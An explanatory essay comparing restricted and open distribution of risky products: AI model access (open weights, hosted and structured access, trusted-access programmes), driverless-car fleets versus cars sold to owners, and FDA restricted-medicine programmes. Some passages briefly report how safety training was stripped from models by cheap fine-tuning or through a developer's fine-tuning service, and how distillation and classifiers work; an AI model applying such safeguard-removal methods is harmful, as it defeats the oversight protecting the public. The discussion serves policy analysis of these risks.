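# Restricted distribution and open sale as ways of controlling the risks of capable AI

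## Who is admitted and who holds the system

Restricted distribution means supplying a product only to people or organisations that meet set conditions, while open sale means supplying anyone who pays or asks. Both are much older than AI. Manufacturers sell some dangerous medicines only through certified doctors and pharmacies, and suppliers of certain chemicals check who is ordering, but most goods are sold to anyone who can pay. AI developers now face the same choice over models that can find security holes in software or help design proteins, because these abilities are useful to attackers as well as to defenders and drug researchers.

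A customer can use an AI model without possessing it, which is not possible with a medicine or a chemical. A developer can therefore open a model to the whole public while keeping the only copy, or carefully vet a dozen customers and give each one a copy to run as they like.

### Weights and remote use

Most of the AI systems at issue are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. During training, a computer repeatedly feeds the model examples, measures how far its outputs miss the target, and adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the error. The final weights are stored in a file, like any other data.

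To answer a question, a computer converts the text into numbers, combines them with the model's weights in a long series of multiplications and additions, and converts the result back into text. Anyone with the file of weights and enough hardware can do this without the developer's help. They can also change how the model behaves by training it further on their own examples, which is called fine-tuning.

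The hardware needed to run a downloadable model can be expensive. Anyone can download Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, but its 405 billion weights fill 405 gigabytes of memory at one byte each. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) puts the minimum for running the model in that form at eight Nvidia H100 chips, or about $200,000 before the cost of servers. At the model's original precision, the memory doubles and the minimum rises to eleven chips. Some cut-down versions of R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, are small enough to run on a personal computer.

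With hosted access, users send requests to a model without receiving its weights. A person types into a web page, or a program sends a request through an application programming interface (API), a channel built for other software. Computers that belong to the developer or its cloud partner run the model and send back the answer. With an open-weight model, the developer posts the weights file for anyone to download.

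The *International AI Safety Report 2026* sets out seven levels of access, from models that outsiders cannot use at all to models whose weights, training data and code anyone may use without restriction. The levels in between include, in order of increasing openness, chat applications, APIs, remote fine-tuning and downloadable weights. Most models that people call "open source" do not reach the most open level, because their developers publish the weights but not the training data and code.

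Developers and users have good reasons to want open weights. A hospital or a bank can run an open-weight model on its own premises and send no data out. Speakers of a language that large companies neglect can fine-tune it for themselves, and researchers can study its internals. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), adds that no provider can later change or discontinue a copy that someone else is running. But Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, call open-weight releases "one-directional" because a developer can release a closed model's weights at any time but cannot take them back. Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes open-weight models, produced the framework together, so the point does not come only from opponents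 of open release.

### Two questions, four combinations

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) argues that the usual debate over whether AI should be open or closed merges two decisions, how capable a system may become and who may obtain a given capability. The second decision needs to be divided further, into admission and holding. Admission is whether the supplier vets its users or serves anyone. Holding is whether the developer or the user keeps and runs the working system. Either choice about admission can be combined with either choice about holding.

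| | Developer holds and runs the system | User holds the system |
|---|---|---|
| **Vetted users only** | A hosted model for approved organisations, such as Claude Mythos 5.2 | A restricted medicine that a patient takes home |
| **Anyone who pays or asks** | A public chatbot, or a ride in a robotaxi | An open-weight model, or a car sold with driving software |

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, currently occupies both cells in the left-hand column with one model. Only vetted security and life-science organisations can use Mythos 5.2, while the general public can use Fable 5.2, but the company's product page, *Claude Mythos 5.2*, describes the two as "the same underlying model". They differ in their safeguards. When Anthropic launched the earlier pair, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, in June 2026, it placed classifiers, separate AI systems that check traffic for signs of misuse, around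 the public version. If they flagged a request about hacking, biology or chemistry, a weaker model answered it, which happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Vetted cyber defenders got the model with the hacking blocks lifted. They did not get the weights, and Anthropic kept their traffic for 30 days for safety monitoring, as it did the public's. OpenAI likewise gives unrestricted use of its cyber-capable models only to vetted researchers, government partners and companies, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Schemes in which a developer gives vetted users stronger models or fewer blocks than the public gets are called trusted-access programmes.

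Letting vetted users hold a product themselves gives less control over software than over physical goods. Under the US Food and Drug Administration's safety programmes for risky medicines, a patient may have to enrol before a pharmacy hands over the pills, but can still give them away at home. A patient who does so has fewer pills left, whereas someone who shares a file of model weights keeps the file, and the recipient can share it again. Toh and Jain would allow "gated downloads" of some models below the frontier, which would let vetted users hold the weights themselves. One careless user could then defeat the vetting by passing them on.

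Holding can also be partial or indirect. A car maker may keep a wireless link to vehicles it has sold. When a model's weights are open, another company can download them and rent out access to the model, which looks to the customer like any other hosted service. That company can see the customer's requests and cut off access, but the original developer can do neither.

Developer-operated deployment is stricter than hosted access because the customer never directs the system and receives only finished work. Toby Shevlane's *Structured Access* (2022) describes an early case. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, used its AlphaFold 2 model to predict the shapes of proteins associated with COVID-19, and at first gave biologists only the predictions, with no interface for querying the model themselves. A robotaxi passenger is in nearly the same position, since the passenger chooses a destination and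 the operator does the driving. This arrangement blocks the most direct route to misuse, because nobody outside the developer can type a harmful request, but the developer has to decide which jobs are worth doing and then do them all.

### Structured access

Shevlane, then at the University of Oxford, used "structured access" for arrangements that let people use an AI system under controls without giving them the means to copy or alter it. He observed that a model is information in a file, which people can inspect, copy and share. It is also a tool when run on the right computer. Structured access lets people use the tool without getting the information needed to rebuild it. He compared this to a keycard that opens certain rooms of a building.

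Developers had mostly been asking which pieces of information to publish. Shevlane thought this could not work well for technology with both good and bad uses because, he argued, there is no halfway point at which people know enough for the beneficial uses but too little for the harmful ones. His example was DialoGPT, a Microsoft chatbot. Its makers worried about offensive output, so they published the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text. Users who found substitute code online could get the full chatbot working, including its offensive output.

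His alternative needs two sets of controls. *Use controls* govern who may use the system, for what and how. Some are built into the software, such as a filter that blocks certain outputs. Others are procedural. For example, a developer that wants to prevent its model from being used for medical diagnosis could vet applicants and turn away those who want diagnoses, instead of removing medical text from the training data. This leaves the model's medical knowledge intact for everyone else.

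*Modification and reproduction controls* stop the user from altering the model, or building another version of it, to escape the use controls. Without them, users can remove a model's safeguards. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, an open-weight model, for less than $200 of computing. A developer that hosts its model can keep the weights and training code private and defend its servers against theft. It must also guard against distillation, in which a rival collects a model's answers in bulk and trains a new model on them. Shevlane suggested limiting the number of queries. Anthropic also used its classifiers for Fable 5 to look for distillation attempts, and sent those requests to the weaker model so that any copy would be trained on inferior answers.

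Theft remains the weak point, since stolen weights would leave the developer in much the same position as if it had released them openly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* records no confirmed public case of such theft as of December 2025, but warns that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the best-resourced attackers.

Shevlane reviewed several attempts to build the same controls into a copy of the model that runs on the customer's machine. One was to distil the model into a smaller, simpler one that is harder to fine-tune. Another added extra weights that leave performance unchanged until somebody alters them, which makes performance collapse. A third encrypted the weights so that the model works well only with a secret key. Licence keys could also expire. But he called the local approach "an uphill struggle", because the user controls the computer and the developer has no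 direct way to watch what happens on it. He accepted that some products have to run locally, such as self-driving cars, which cannot count on an internet connection.

Remote access lets the developer require users to log in, offer different terms to different groups, and watch for breaches of its rules. OpenAI sorted proposed uses of GPT-3, its large language model of 2020, into those it considered generally safe, those it banned and those it judged case by case. The developer can also change the rules as it learns, and withdraw an ability that proves dangerous. Shevlane stressed this last point because nobody can forecast all the effects of a technology before its release.

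A developer can host a model and still let outsiders adapt and study it. It can fine-tune the model for a customer after checking the proposed change, or run a researcher's analysis tool on the weights and send back the results. Every such service also creates a vulnerability. Toh and Jain cite researchers who used a developer's own fine-tuning service to strip the safety training from its closed model. But the host has the advantage that it can detect such an attack and end the attacker's access.

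Shevlane compared access to AI with access to DNA synthesis. Laboratories that print DNA to order can screen each order for sequences that might help to make a biological weapon, and the customer never operates the printer. As the printers spread, some scientists have called for built-in locks that limit what they can print. Screening at the laboratory corresponds to hosted access, and the lock corresponds to a protected local copy. The comparison fits the machine better than its product, because the customer takes the DNA away.

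### Monitoring, recall and misuse

Who holds the system affects how well the developer can monitor its use and recall it, meaning withdraw or repair it once it is in use. A developer that hosts the system can log requests, investigate abuse, suspend an account, tighten a filter for every user at once or retire the model. Toh and Jain list these powers and note that a developer loses all of them over any copy that someone downloads. AISI's researchers agree and describe the loss as permanent. A website such as Hugging Face, where developers post models, can take a file down, which deters casual users but does not affect copies that people have already saved. Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, add that the users a developer most wants to reach with a safety fix have the strongest reason to refuse it.

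A host might not use these powers. A company that never examines its logs learns little more about how its model is used than one that gave its model away. A customer can also hide a harmful project by splitting it into requests that each look harmless.

The third thing to test is misuse, which depends on what other tools people have as well as on who can use the model. Vetting keeps some people out and classifiers block some requests, but a person with bad intentions may be able to use another model, or may not need one. The relevant measure is marginal risk, the risk that a release adds beyond what people could already do with other available tools. A developer that can monitor all its users and shut off their access may still prevent little harm if an equally capable model is free to download elsewhere.

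### Safety and commercial motives

Companies also have commercial reasons to keep a model hosted. OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for selling access to its models through an API instead of open-sourcing them. The first was revenue to pay for its research. The second was that the models were so large and costly to run that few outsiders could have used a download. The third was misuse, because the company could not predict what people would do with the models and an API let it adjust access afterwards. OpenAI repeated the revenue and misuse arguments in a later comment to the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration. Seger and colleagues (2023) wrote that some large AI laboratories had restricted access because of concerns about both competition and misuse, while others, including Meta, chose to open-source their models.

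Scarce computing power gives a developer another reason to limit its customers. Anthropic released its first Mythos model to a small group in April 2026. *Anthropic's Capacity Pinch Cracks the Door for OpenAI* (Lee, 2026) reports that sceptics asked whether the company limited the release because it could not serve everyone who wanted the model. Anthropic said its motive was purely safety, but outsiders could not tell from the limited release alone which explanation was correct.

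A laboratory might also adopt the strictest arrangement, keeping its top model to itself, for commercial reasons. In July 2026, the technology newsletter Big Technology argued in *When Artificial Intelligence Is Too Valuable To Sell* that this might be the best choice for a laboratory with a narrow lead. The laboratory would sell only products built with the model, leaving competitors to use older technology. The newsletter conceded that this would probably destroy the laboratory's API revenue, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, disavowed the idea.

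A restriction is therefore little evidence of a developer's motive unless it also disadvantages the developer. Anthropic tuned Fable 5's classifiers so cautiously that they caught harmless requests, and admitted that this would frustrate some users. That is better evidence of a concern for safety than the decision to host the model, which the company had commercial reasons to make anyway. The motive for blocking distillation is harder to judge. Anthropic said it feared that someone would release a copy without safeguards, but the block also protects its sales from cheaper imitations.

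## Operating the system yourself: driverless fleets and cars sold to drivers

Anyone with a smartphone can hail a driverless taxi in San Francisco or Phoenix. Waymo, the largest American operator and a sister company of Google, controls the risk by running the cars itself. It does not check its passengers' driving records or ask why they are travelling. Tesla has for years sold driving software to car owners, who must watch the road while the software is in use. Neither company vets its users the way a trusted-access programme does, so the main difference in control is who operates the car.

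A robotaxi passenger has little to misuse, though mischief is still possible. In August 2026 Fortune reported that a San Francisco prankster got 50 Waymos ordered to the same street. An operator can deal with that by refusing trips to the street, without learning anything about the people who ordered them.

### Levels of automation and responsibility

SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into levels from 0 (none) to 5 (the car can drive itself anywhere). At Level 2, the software steers, accelerates and brakes, but a human must watch the road constantly and step in when the software makes a mistake. At Level 4, the software does all the driving within set limits and must bring the car to a safe stop by itself if something goes wrong. These limits, which engineers call the operational design domain, cover the roads, speeds and weather for which the developer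 designed the system.

The same model of car can run at either level. Tesla's Model Y works as a driverless taxi in several cities in Texas and Florida, but it is a Level 2 car when an owner uses the company's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) software. Tesla's *FSD Supervised Rideshare Terms of Service* also call the cars in its ride service with human drivers "L2" vehicles. The Autopian describes the Cybercab, Tesla's two-seater without a steering wheel or pedals, as Level 4.

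At Level 2 the human is still the driver. Tesla's subscription agreement makes owners, and anyone they allow to drive, "always responsible" for safe operation and for traffic violations while the software is on. But people outside the agreement can still sue Tesla. In August 2025 a Miami jury found Tesla one-third responsible, and the driver two-thirds responsible, for a 2019 crash. The driver was using Autopilot, Tesla's simpler driver-assistance system, when he reached for a dropped phone and killed a woman standing by the road. The jury ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million, most of it in punitive damages.

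At Level 4 the passenger is not driving, so responsibility moves towards the company, though the details depend on state law and on what caused a crash. California now lets police send the company a notice when one of its driverless cars breaks a traffic rule, because there is no driver to ticket.

### How Waymo controls its fleet

Waymo chooses its service area, maps the streets in advance, and allows only trips that stay inside the area. In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) must also approve the area. The rules in California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) require a company to test with a safety driver behind the wheel, and then without one, before it applies to run a commercial service. Each phase requires at least 50,000 miles of testing for ordinary cars. The company must also prepare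 a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that its vehicles, software and operations are safe.

Expansion then happens in stages. Until November 2025 Waymo's permit covered the San Francisco Peninsula, San Jose and an area mostly within the Los Angeles city limits. On November 21 the DMV extended it to the whole Bay Area, Sacramento and nearly all of Southern California, according to CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis*. A permit sets where a company may operate, but the company decides when to start service there, and Waymo had not yet given a timetable for the new areas. Waymo also drove autonomously on freeways for years before it offered freeway trips to California passengers in November 2025.

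When a car's software cannot handle a situation, such as an unusual road closure, it can send a request to a remote worker. Waymo's remote workers answer the software's questions or suggest a path, while the software keeps control of the steering and brakes. In *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026), Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, objects to calling this autonomous driving because so many people work behind the scenes. California's new rules set training and licensing standards for these workers and require companies to answer calls from police and firefighters within 30 seconds.

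The operator also maintains the vehicles, so it can clean the sensors, replace worn tyres and take a faulty car off the road without persuading an owner. In *Regulating Robotaxis*, Bryant Walker Smith and Matthew Wansley expect this to make robotaxis safer than even privately owned driverless cars. The average American vehicle is more than twelve years old, and they think robotaxi fleets will stay much newer.

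Central control lets the authorities act on the whole fleet. Under the California rules, local emergency officials can send a company an electronic order that closes an area, for example around a fire, and the company must direct its cars to leave within two minutes. The DMV can also limit a fleet's size, speed or locations, or the weather it operates in. This lets it deal with one dangerous kind of road without withdrawing the whole permit, as it did with Waymo in November 2026.

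### The freeway pauses of 2026

Waymo's cars began entering closed freeway construction zones in the spring of 2026. Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* counts 13 such incidents in federal records, six in Phoenix and seven in the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo told the regulator that its cars in Phoenix had driven past ramp closure signs without recognising them. It said that in the Bay Area the software had sometimes prioritised avoiding another hazard and at other times failed to recognise the construction zone. In a post quoted by SFist (2026), one Bay Area passenger wrote that he "felt utterly helpless" when his car went through cones at highway speed with the police behind it.

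Waymo's internal Field Safety Committee suspended freeway driving in Phoenix while engineers worked on the problem. In May Waymo paused freeway rides in every city, and it gradually resumed them from late July. California's DMV had also imposed a restriction, and Waymo had taken corrective action.

The corrections did not work well enough. On November 5 three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. In a separate incident in the city, a Waymo tried to get around highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic. On November 11 the DMV called the company's freeway operations an "imminent hazard to public safety" and barred its driverless cars from California freeways. Waymo then stopped driverless freeway rides in its other markets, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin. According to Sataua, Waymo kept testing on freeways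 with specialists behind the wheel and running its service on ordinary streets, where it provides more than half a million rides a week. The DMV will lift the ban when Waymo can show that its cars detect and respond safely to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards.

Waymo said the November incidents caused no collisions or injuries, so the operating model allowed both the state and the company to act on every car at once before anyone was hurt. But the May pause had been just as complete, and the cars returned to freeways with the underlying problem unsolved. Central control makes it easy to stop a fleet, but finding the right repair is as hard as in any other car. Central control also spreads mistakes, because cars running the same software can misread a closure sign in several cities, while a human driver who misreads one endangers a single stretch of road.

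### Cruise and the missing seconds

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, was Waymo's main American rival in 2023. On October 2 of that year, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the road and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked, struck her and stopped. Its software then misjudged the collision and began to pull the car over, dragging her about 20 feet.

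Cruise met the DMV the next day and showed officials video from the car. The DMV later said that it had seen the collision and the first stop but not the dragging, and that it had learned of the car's second movement from another government agency. On October 24 it suspended Cruise's permits. Two days later the company paused its driverless cars across the country.

Cruise insisted that it had played the whole video. Lawyers hired by the company reported in January 2024 that employees had tried to, but that a poor internet connection had hampered the playback. They also found that staff who knew about the dragging had not mentioned it because they had decided to rely on the video to show it. Cruise's written report to the federal road-safety regulator also omitted the dragging. In 2024 the company agreed to pay that regulator $1.5 million, and in a separate agreement with federal prosecutors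 it admitted to submitting a false report and accepted a $500,000 fine. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business that December. A later paper from the California State Assembly lists Cruise as the only company that had lost both its deployment permit and its permit for driverless testing.

The fleet had been easy to stop, but the people with the authority to stop it did not get the information they needed. Cruise had a recording of the entire event, which an ordinary driver would not have had, but the state depended on Cruise to hand it over and explain it. An operator's monitoring of its system protects the public only if the operator acts on what it sees or somebody else can see it too.

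### Driving software sold to owners

Tesla leaves far more to its customers. An owner decides when, where and in what weather to turn on Full Self-Driving (Supervised), and is supposed to watch the road throughout. Tesla keeps a wireless link to the car, so it can collect data, change the software and, under its subscription agreement, suspend a customer who uses the system for "anything unauthorized or inappropriate". The car can monitor a driver's eyes and hands and issue warnings, but Tesla cannot make the driver pay attention, so safety ultimately depends on someone it does not employ or train.

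That safeguard is weak because software that drives well for hours gives the driver little to do, and people are bad at watching for rare failures. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, reviewed 956 crashes in an investigation of Autopilot that it closed in April 2024. It found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse had apparently played a part. In 59 of the crashes it examined, the driver would have had at least five seconds to see the hazard and react.

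The product's name could also mislead drivers. Tesla sold the more advanced software as "Full Self-Driving Capability" from 2016 and charged as much as $15,000 for it, according to ArenaEV. It added the word "Supervised" only in March 2024, along with a fine-print notice that the system needs an active driver. A robotaxi company does not depend on its customers' understanding in this way. A Waymo passenger who wrongly believes the car can handle any road will still travel only on roads Waymo has chosen.

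### What regulators learn about crashes

Since 2021 NHTSA has required companies to report certain crashes under a standing general order, which covers both Level 2 driver assistance and driverless systems if they were on at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash. Companies must report much more about driverless cars. Robotaxi operators have to report even crashes that cause only property damage, although a third amendment in June 2025 exempted those with damage under about $1,000. For Level 2 systems, the order covers only crashes that kill someone, send someone to hospital, set off an airbag or involve a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user, so the federal data leave out a crash that only dents the bumper of an owner's car, even if the software caused it.

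A company can report only the crashes it knows about. A robotaxi has sensors on all sides that record a collision, and its operator has to collect the car if it is damaged. The maker of a car sold to a private owner may receive an automatic signal, as Tesla usually does, or it may hear about the crash months later from a complaint or a lawsuit. A manufacturer with good wireless data can therefore appear to have more crashes than one whose cars send back little. The order also doesn't require companies to report how many miles their systems have driven, and nobody can calculate a crash rate without that figure. Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily.

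The federal order also misses dangerous behaviour that does not end in a crash. The three cars that drove into the closure near Burlingame hit nothing, so the order would not have required a crash report. California's new rules partly fill this gap by requiring driverless-car companies to report miles travelled, system failures, hard braking and cars that get stuck. A regulator can get such records far more easily from a few fleet operators than from millions of car owners.

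### Waymo's record against human drivers

Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. The company reports that, over that distance, they had 82% fewer crashes causing any injury than average human drivers would have had in the same places, and 95% fewer causing serious injury or death. That is roughly 180 injury crashes, compared with about 1,020 at the human rate. The count includes crashes that were the other driver's fault.

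| Area | Driverless miles (millions) | Waymo injury crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | −71% |
| San Francisco Bay Area | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | −90% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | −65% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | −84% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | −87% |
| All areas | 271.3 | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |

Waymo counts its own crashes from the federal reports, so outsiders can check the count. For the human benchmark, it uses police crash records and official estimates of miles driven, limited to passenger vehicles on surface streets in the counties it serves. It then gives more weight to the parts of each county where its cars drive most, because dense city districts have more crashes per mile than quiet ones.

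Both rates in the comparison measure crashed vehicles per mile rather than crashes per mile. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles but one crashed vehicle for every 100 miles. The vehicle rate is the right one to compare with a single company's fleet. The choice matters because the national rate in 2022 was 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles.

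Another adjustment favours Waymo. NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to police, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to compensate. This is reasonable because Waymo reports almost all of its own crashes, but the estimate is national and may be wrong for a particular city. Without the correction, the benchmark would fall to about 2.6 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's advantage would shrink but still be about 74%.

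Other limits are harder to quantify. The benchmark leaves out freeways, so it cannot show whether Waymo is safer than human drivers there. It also does not adjust for time of day, although crash rates are higher late at night. None of the five areas gets much snow. The 95% reduction in the most serious crashes is based on very few events, about three compared with the 58 expected at the human rate. The software also keeps changing, and Reimer warned Sataua that many of the miles come from versions that may differ from the one now on the road.

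The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, separately analyzed about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. It compared them with roughly 222 billion miles driven by humans in the same four cities, according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026). Waymo had 1.28 crashes serious enough to report to the police per million miles, 68% fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026) gives reductions of 76% in Phoenix and 71% in Los Angeles, but only 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, Waymo's rate was higher than that of human drivers, but that figure is probably based on very few miles, since the company did not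 open its public service there until 2025.

The two analyses are furthest apart in Austin, where Waymo's own comparison shows an 84% reduction, and they also differ widely in San Francisco, at 35% and 90%. The IIHS counted police-reportable crashes, many of which hurt nobody, and used data from earlier driving, while Waymo counted injuries and adjusted for the districts where its cars drive. There is strong evidence that Waymo's cars crash less than the average human driver on city streets, but the exact size of the advantage depends on which crashes one counts and which human drivers one uses for comparison.

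Tesla's published figures cannot be compared with these. The company reports how far its customers' cars travel between crashes with the software on, and compares that distance with averages for other driving. But the figure measures the driver and the software together, because a supervising driver who grabs the wheel in time can prevent a crash when the software fails. Owners also choose when to use the system and can switch it off on difficult streets. Tesla counts a crash if the software was on in the five seconds before impact, compared with 30 seconds under the federal order, and concentrates on crashes severe enough to set off an airbag or a similar restraint. A national average would be a poor benchmark in any case, because Waymo's human benchmark is more than three times as high in San Francisco as in Phoenix.

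### Separating operation from technology

Even a perfect comparison between Waymo and Tesla would not show how much safety comes from a company operating the cars itself, because the two companies also use different technology. Waymo's cars combine cameras with radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, and they rely on detailed maps. Tesla uses only cameras and a single end-to-end neural network, which turns camera images directly into driving commands. Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs Waymo's onboard software, said in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* that purely end-to-end systems had failed to meet the company's safety standard. Waymo has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but a company could put either kind of software in a taxi fleet or in a car for sale.

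Waymo's safety advantage over human drivers also comes from both the technology and the way the fleet is run. Removing the human driver prevents crashes caused by drinking or falling asleep, whoever owns the car. But Waymo's cars are also fairly new and professionally maintained, while the human benchmark includes old cars with worn brakes. The age of the cars seems to explain little of the gap. Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re studied liability claims over 25.3 million driverless miles and found 92% fewer injury claims than for human drivers in general, and 90% fewer than for people driving latest-generation cars.

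The cleanest test would compare cars of the same model running the same software, some operated by a company and others supervised by their private owners. Tesla comes closest to this with the Model Y, but its driverless fleet is young. On September 3, 2026, the company announced that its robotaxis had passed one million miles without a human supervisor in the car, up from 380,000 in late July (James, 2026, *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*). At the rate Waymo gives for human drivers in Austin, a fleet would have a crash causing serious injury about once every six million miles, so a million miles without one would be little evidence of its safety.

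The effect of a company operating its own cars is easier to see in the specific powers it gains than in crash rates. Waymo could take its cars off freeways and still carry passengers on other roads. Tesla could also switch off its software on freeways by wireless update, though its customers could still drive there by hand. A company can therefore stop an automated system through its connection to the car, even if it doesn't operate the car. Operating the car also lets the company choose routes, use remote staff and handle maintenance, and it removes the need for an attentive owner.

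### Driverless cars for private owners

Tesla is moving from supervised software towards operating its own fleet. By November 19, 2026, it was serving riders in Austin, Dallas, Houston, Fort Worth, San Antonio, Tampa, Orlando and Miami, according to Kothari in *The Tesla Cybercab Is Now Available In Dallas*. The Cybercab operated only in Austin and Dallas, and the other cities had the Model Y. In the San Francisco Bay Area, Tesla still had human drivers supervise the cars because of California's rules. Kothari attributes the concentration in Texas and Florida to lighter regulation, which lets Tesla add cars and expand its service areas faster.

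Tesla has begun taking orders for Cybercabs from invited private buyers. According to Potter's *Tesla Cybercab Orders Open At $29,990. Subscription Is Mandatory*, buyers pay $29,990 plus $299 a month for a subscription, without which the car will not run. The car drives only inside Tesla's robotaxi service areas. Tesla can change the boundaries of these areas and can suspend the car's autonomous driving if the owner breaks the agreement. Deliveries are due to begin in Austin in December 2026.

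These terms leave the buyer with less control than the word "owner" suggests. Someone who loses access to Full Self-Driving (Supervised) can still drive the car by hand, but a Cybercab without its software is a car that nobody can drive in the normal way. Tesla can still decide where and whether a privately owned Cybercab runs, as it does with its own taxis, so control of the working system is closer to that of a robotaxi than a conventional car.

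Tesla's plan to sell Cybercabs to private customers is still small and could run into trouble with regulators. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said in October that the company would own the vast majority of Cybercabs. Hogan writes in *Tesla Says Cybercab Customer Deliveries Will Begin Soon* that the first private customers will more or less be beta testers. NHTSA is examining whether Tesla was entitled to certify that a car without manual controls meets federal safety standards, which generally assume such controls.

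Private ownership would also change whom regulators deal with. Smith and Wansley argue that fleets are easier to regulate because a company can follow complicated rules better than an individual can, and because burdens on a few companies provoke less political resistance than burdens on tens of millions of owners. They expect the opportunity to regulate to shrink as automated driving becomes more popular. They also worry that a few fleet operators could dominate local transport. A regulator could still order Tesla to keep every Cybercab off a freeway, whoever owned it, but it would be harder to make sure that each owner replaces worn tyres and keeps the cameras clean.

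## Certifying everyone who handles a product: restricted medicines

Unlike a car maker, which can keep a wireless link to the cars it has sold, a drug company cannot tell whether a patient swallows a capsule, saves it or gives it to a friend. For most prescription medicines in the United States, the company relies on a printed label and on the judgement of doctors and pharmacists. For several dozen riskier ones, the FDA requires a safety programme called a Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS). *REMS Logic Model* (Toyserkani, Robottom and Morrato, 2025) reports 73 active programmes in January 2025, 69 of which set binding conditions for prescribing, dispensing or taking the drug.

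### The 2007 law

Congress created the REMS system in the Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act of 2007, three years after Merck withdrew its painkiller Vioxx because of heart attacks among users. A few drugs already had restricted programmes, but the Act gave the FDA a general power to demand one, either before it approves a drug or later, if new evidence of a serious risk appears. The agency has to consider how many people will take the drug, how ill they are, how much it is likely to help them, how long they will take it and how bad the side effects could be.

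The binding conditions are called elements to assure safe use. Under the U.S. Code's *Risk evaluation and mitigation strategies*, the FDA can impose them only on an effective drug that it could not otherwise approve, or would otherwise withdraw. The alternative to restriction is therefore, at least in law, no sale. For example, the makers of natalizumab, an infusion for multiple sclerosis and Crohn's disease, took it off the market in 2005 because it can let a virus cause an often fatal brain infection. It returned the next year under a restricted programme.

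The manufacturer drafts the programme, and the FDA reviews it and can demand changes. The manufacturer then sets it up, runs it and pays for it, often hiring a contractor to operate the database and the call centre. Doctors, pharmacists and patients also spend time on it. Companies that sell versions of the same drug may share one programme. The Congressional Research Service (2017) describes the strictest programmes as controlling the whole supply chain, so that the drug reaches only patients with prescriptions from authorised doctors or pharmacies.

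A manufacturer that breaks the terms can face penalties of $250,000 to $10 million and lose the right to sell the drug, according to *Don't sell out safety* (Worthy, 2016), a patient-advocacy group's defence of the system. Because the legal duty falls on the manufacturer, it has to police the doctors and pharmacies its sales depend on. The law requires the FDA to avoid undue burdens on patients, especially those who are seriously ill or live far from a clinic, and it forbids manufacturers to use the conditions to block generic competitors.

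### The six elements

The law lists six elements, which the FDA can combine as it sees fit. The FDA's *What's in a REMS?* gives an example of each.

- Doctors who prescribe the drug need particular training, experience or certification. To become certified, a doctor may have to enrol, take a course and agree to counsel patients about the risk.
- Pharmacies, clinics or hospitals that dispense the drug need certification. A certified pharmacy trains its staff and may have to check that the doctor is certified and the patient enrolled.
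- Patients can receive the drug only in certain settings, such as hospitals with the staff and supplies to treat a dangerous reaction on the spot.
- The pharmacy needs evidence of safe use before it hands over the drug, such as a laboratory result.
- Patients undergo monitoring during treatment or afterwards. People taking the epilepsy drug vigabatrin, which can permanently damage their sight, had to have an eye test every 90 days until June 2016, when the test became voluntary.
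- Patients join a registry that follows what happens to them. Some registries include everyone who takes the drug, and others only those who suffer the side effect in question.

Most programmes that restrict a medicine certify the people who handle it and let patients take it home. Huynh, Toyserkani and Morrato (2021), in *Pragmatic applications of implementation science frameworks to regulatory science*, examined the 23 programmes with binding conditions that the FDA approved from 2014 to 2018. Twenty required certified dispensers and 18 required trained or certified prescribers, but only seven confined the drug to particular settings and four enrolled patients in a registry.

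### One prescription through iPLEDGE

Isotretinoin, which Roche first sold as Accutane in 1982, clears severe acne that other treatments have not cleared. It can also cause serious defects of the brain, heart and face in a fetus, even after a short exposure. Since March 2006, every American patient has had to get it through a programme called iPLEDGE. According to the FDA's *Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS) for Isotretinoin Products* (2023), which sets out the rules at the time, iPLEDGE is the largest REMS, with more than 20,000 prescribers, 50,000 pharmacies and 300,000 new patients a year.

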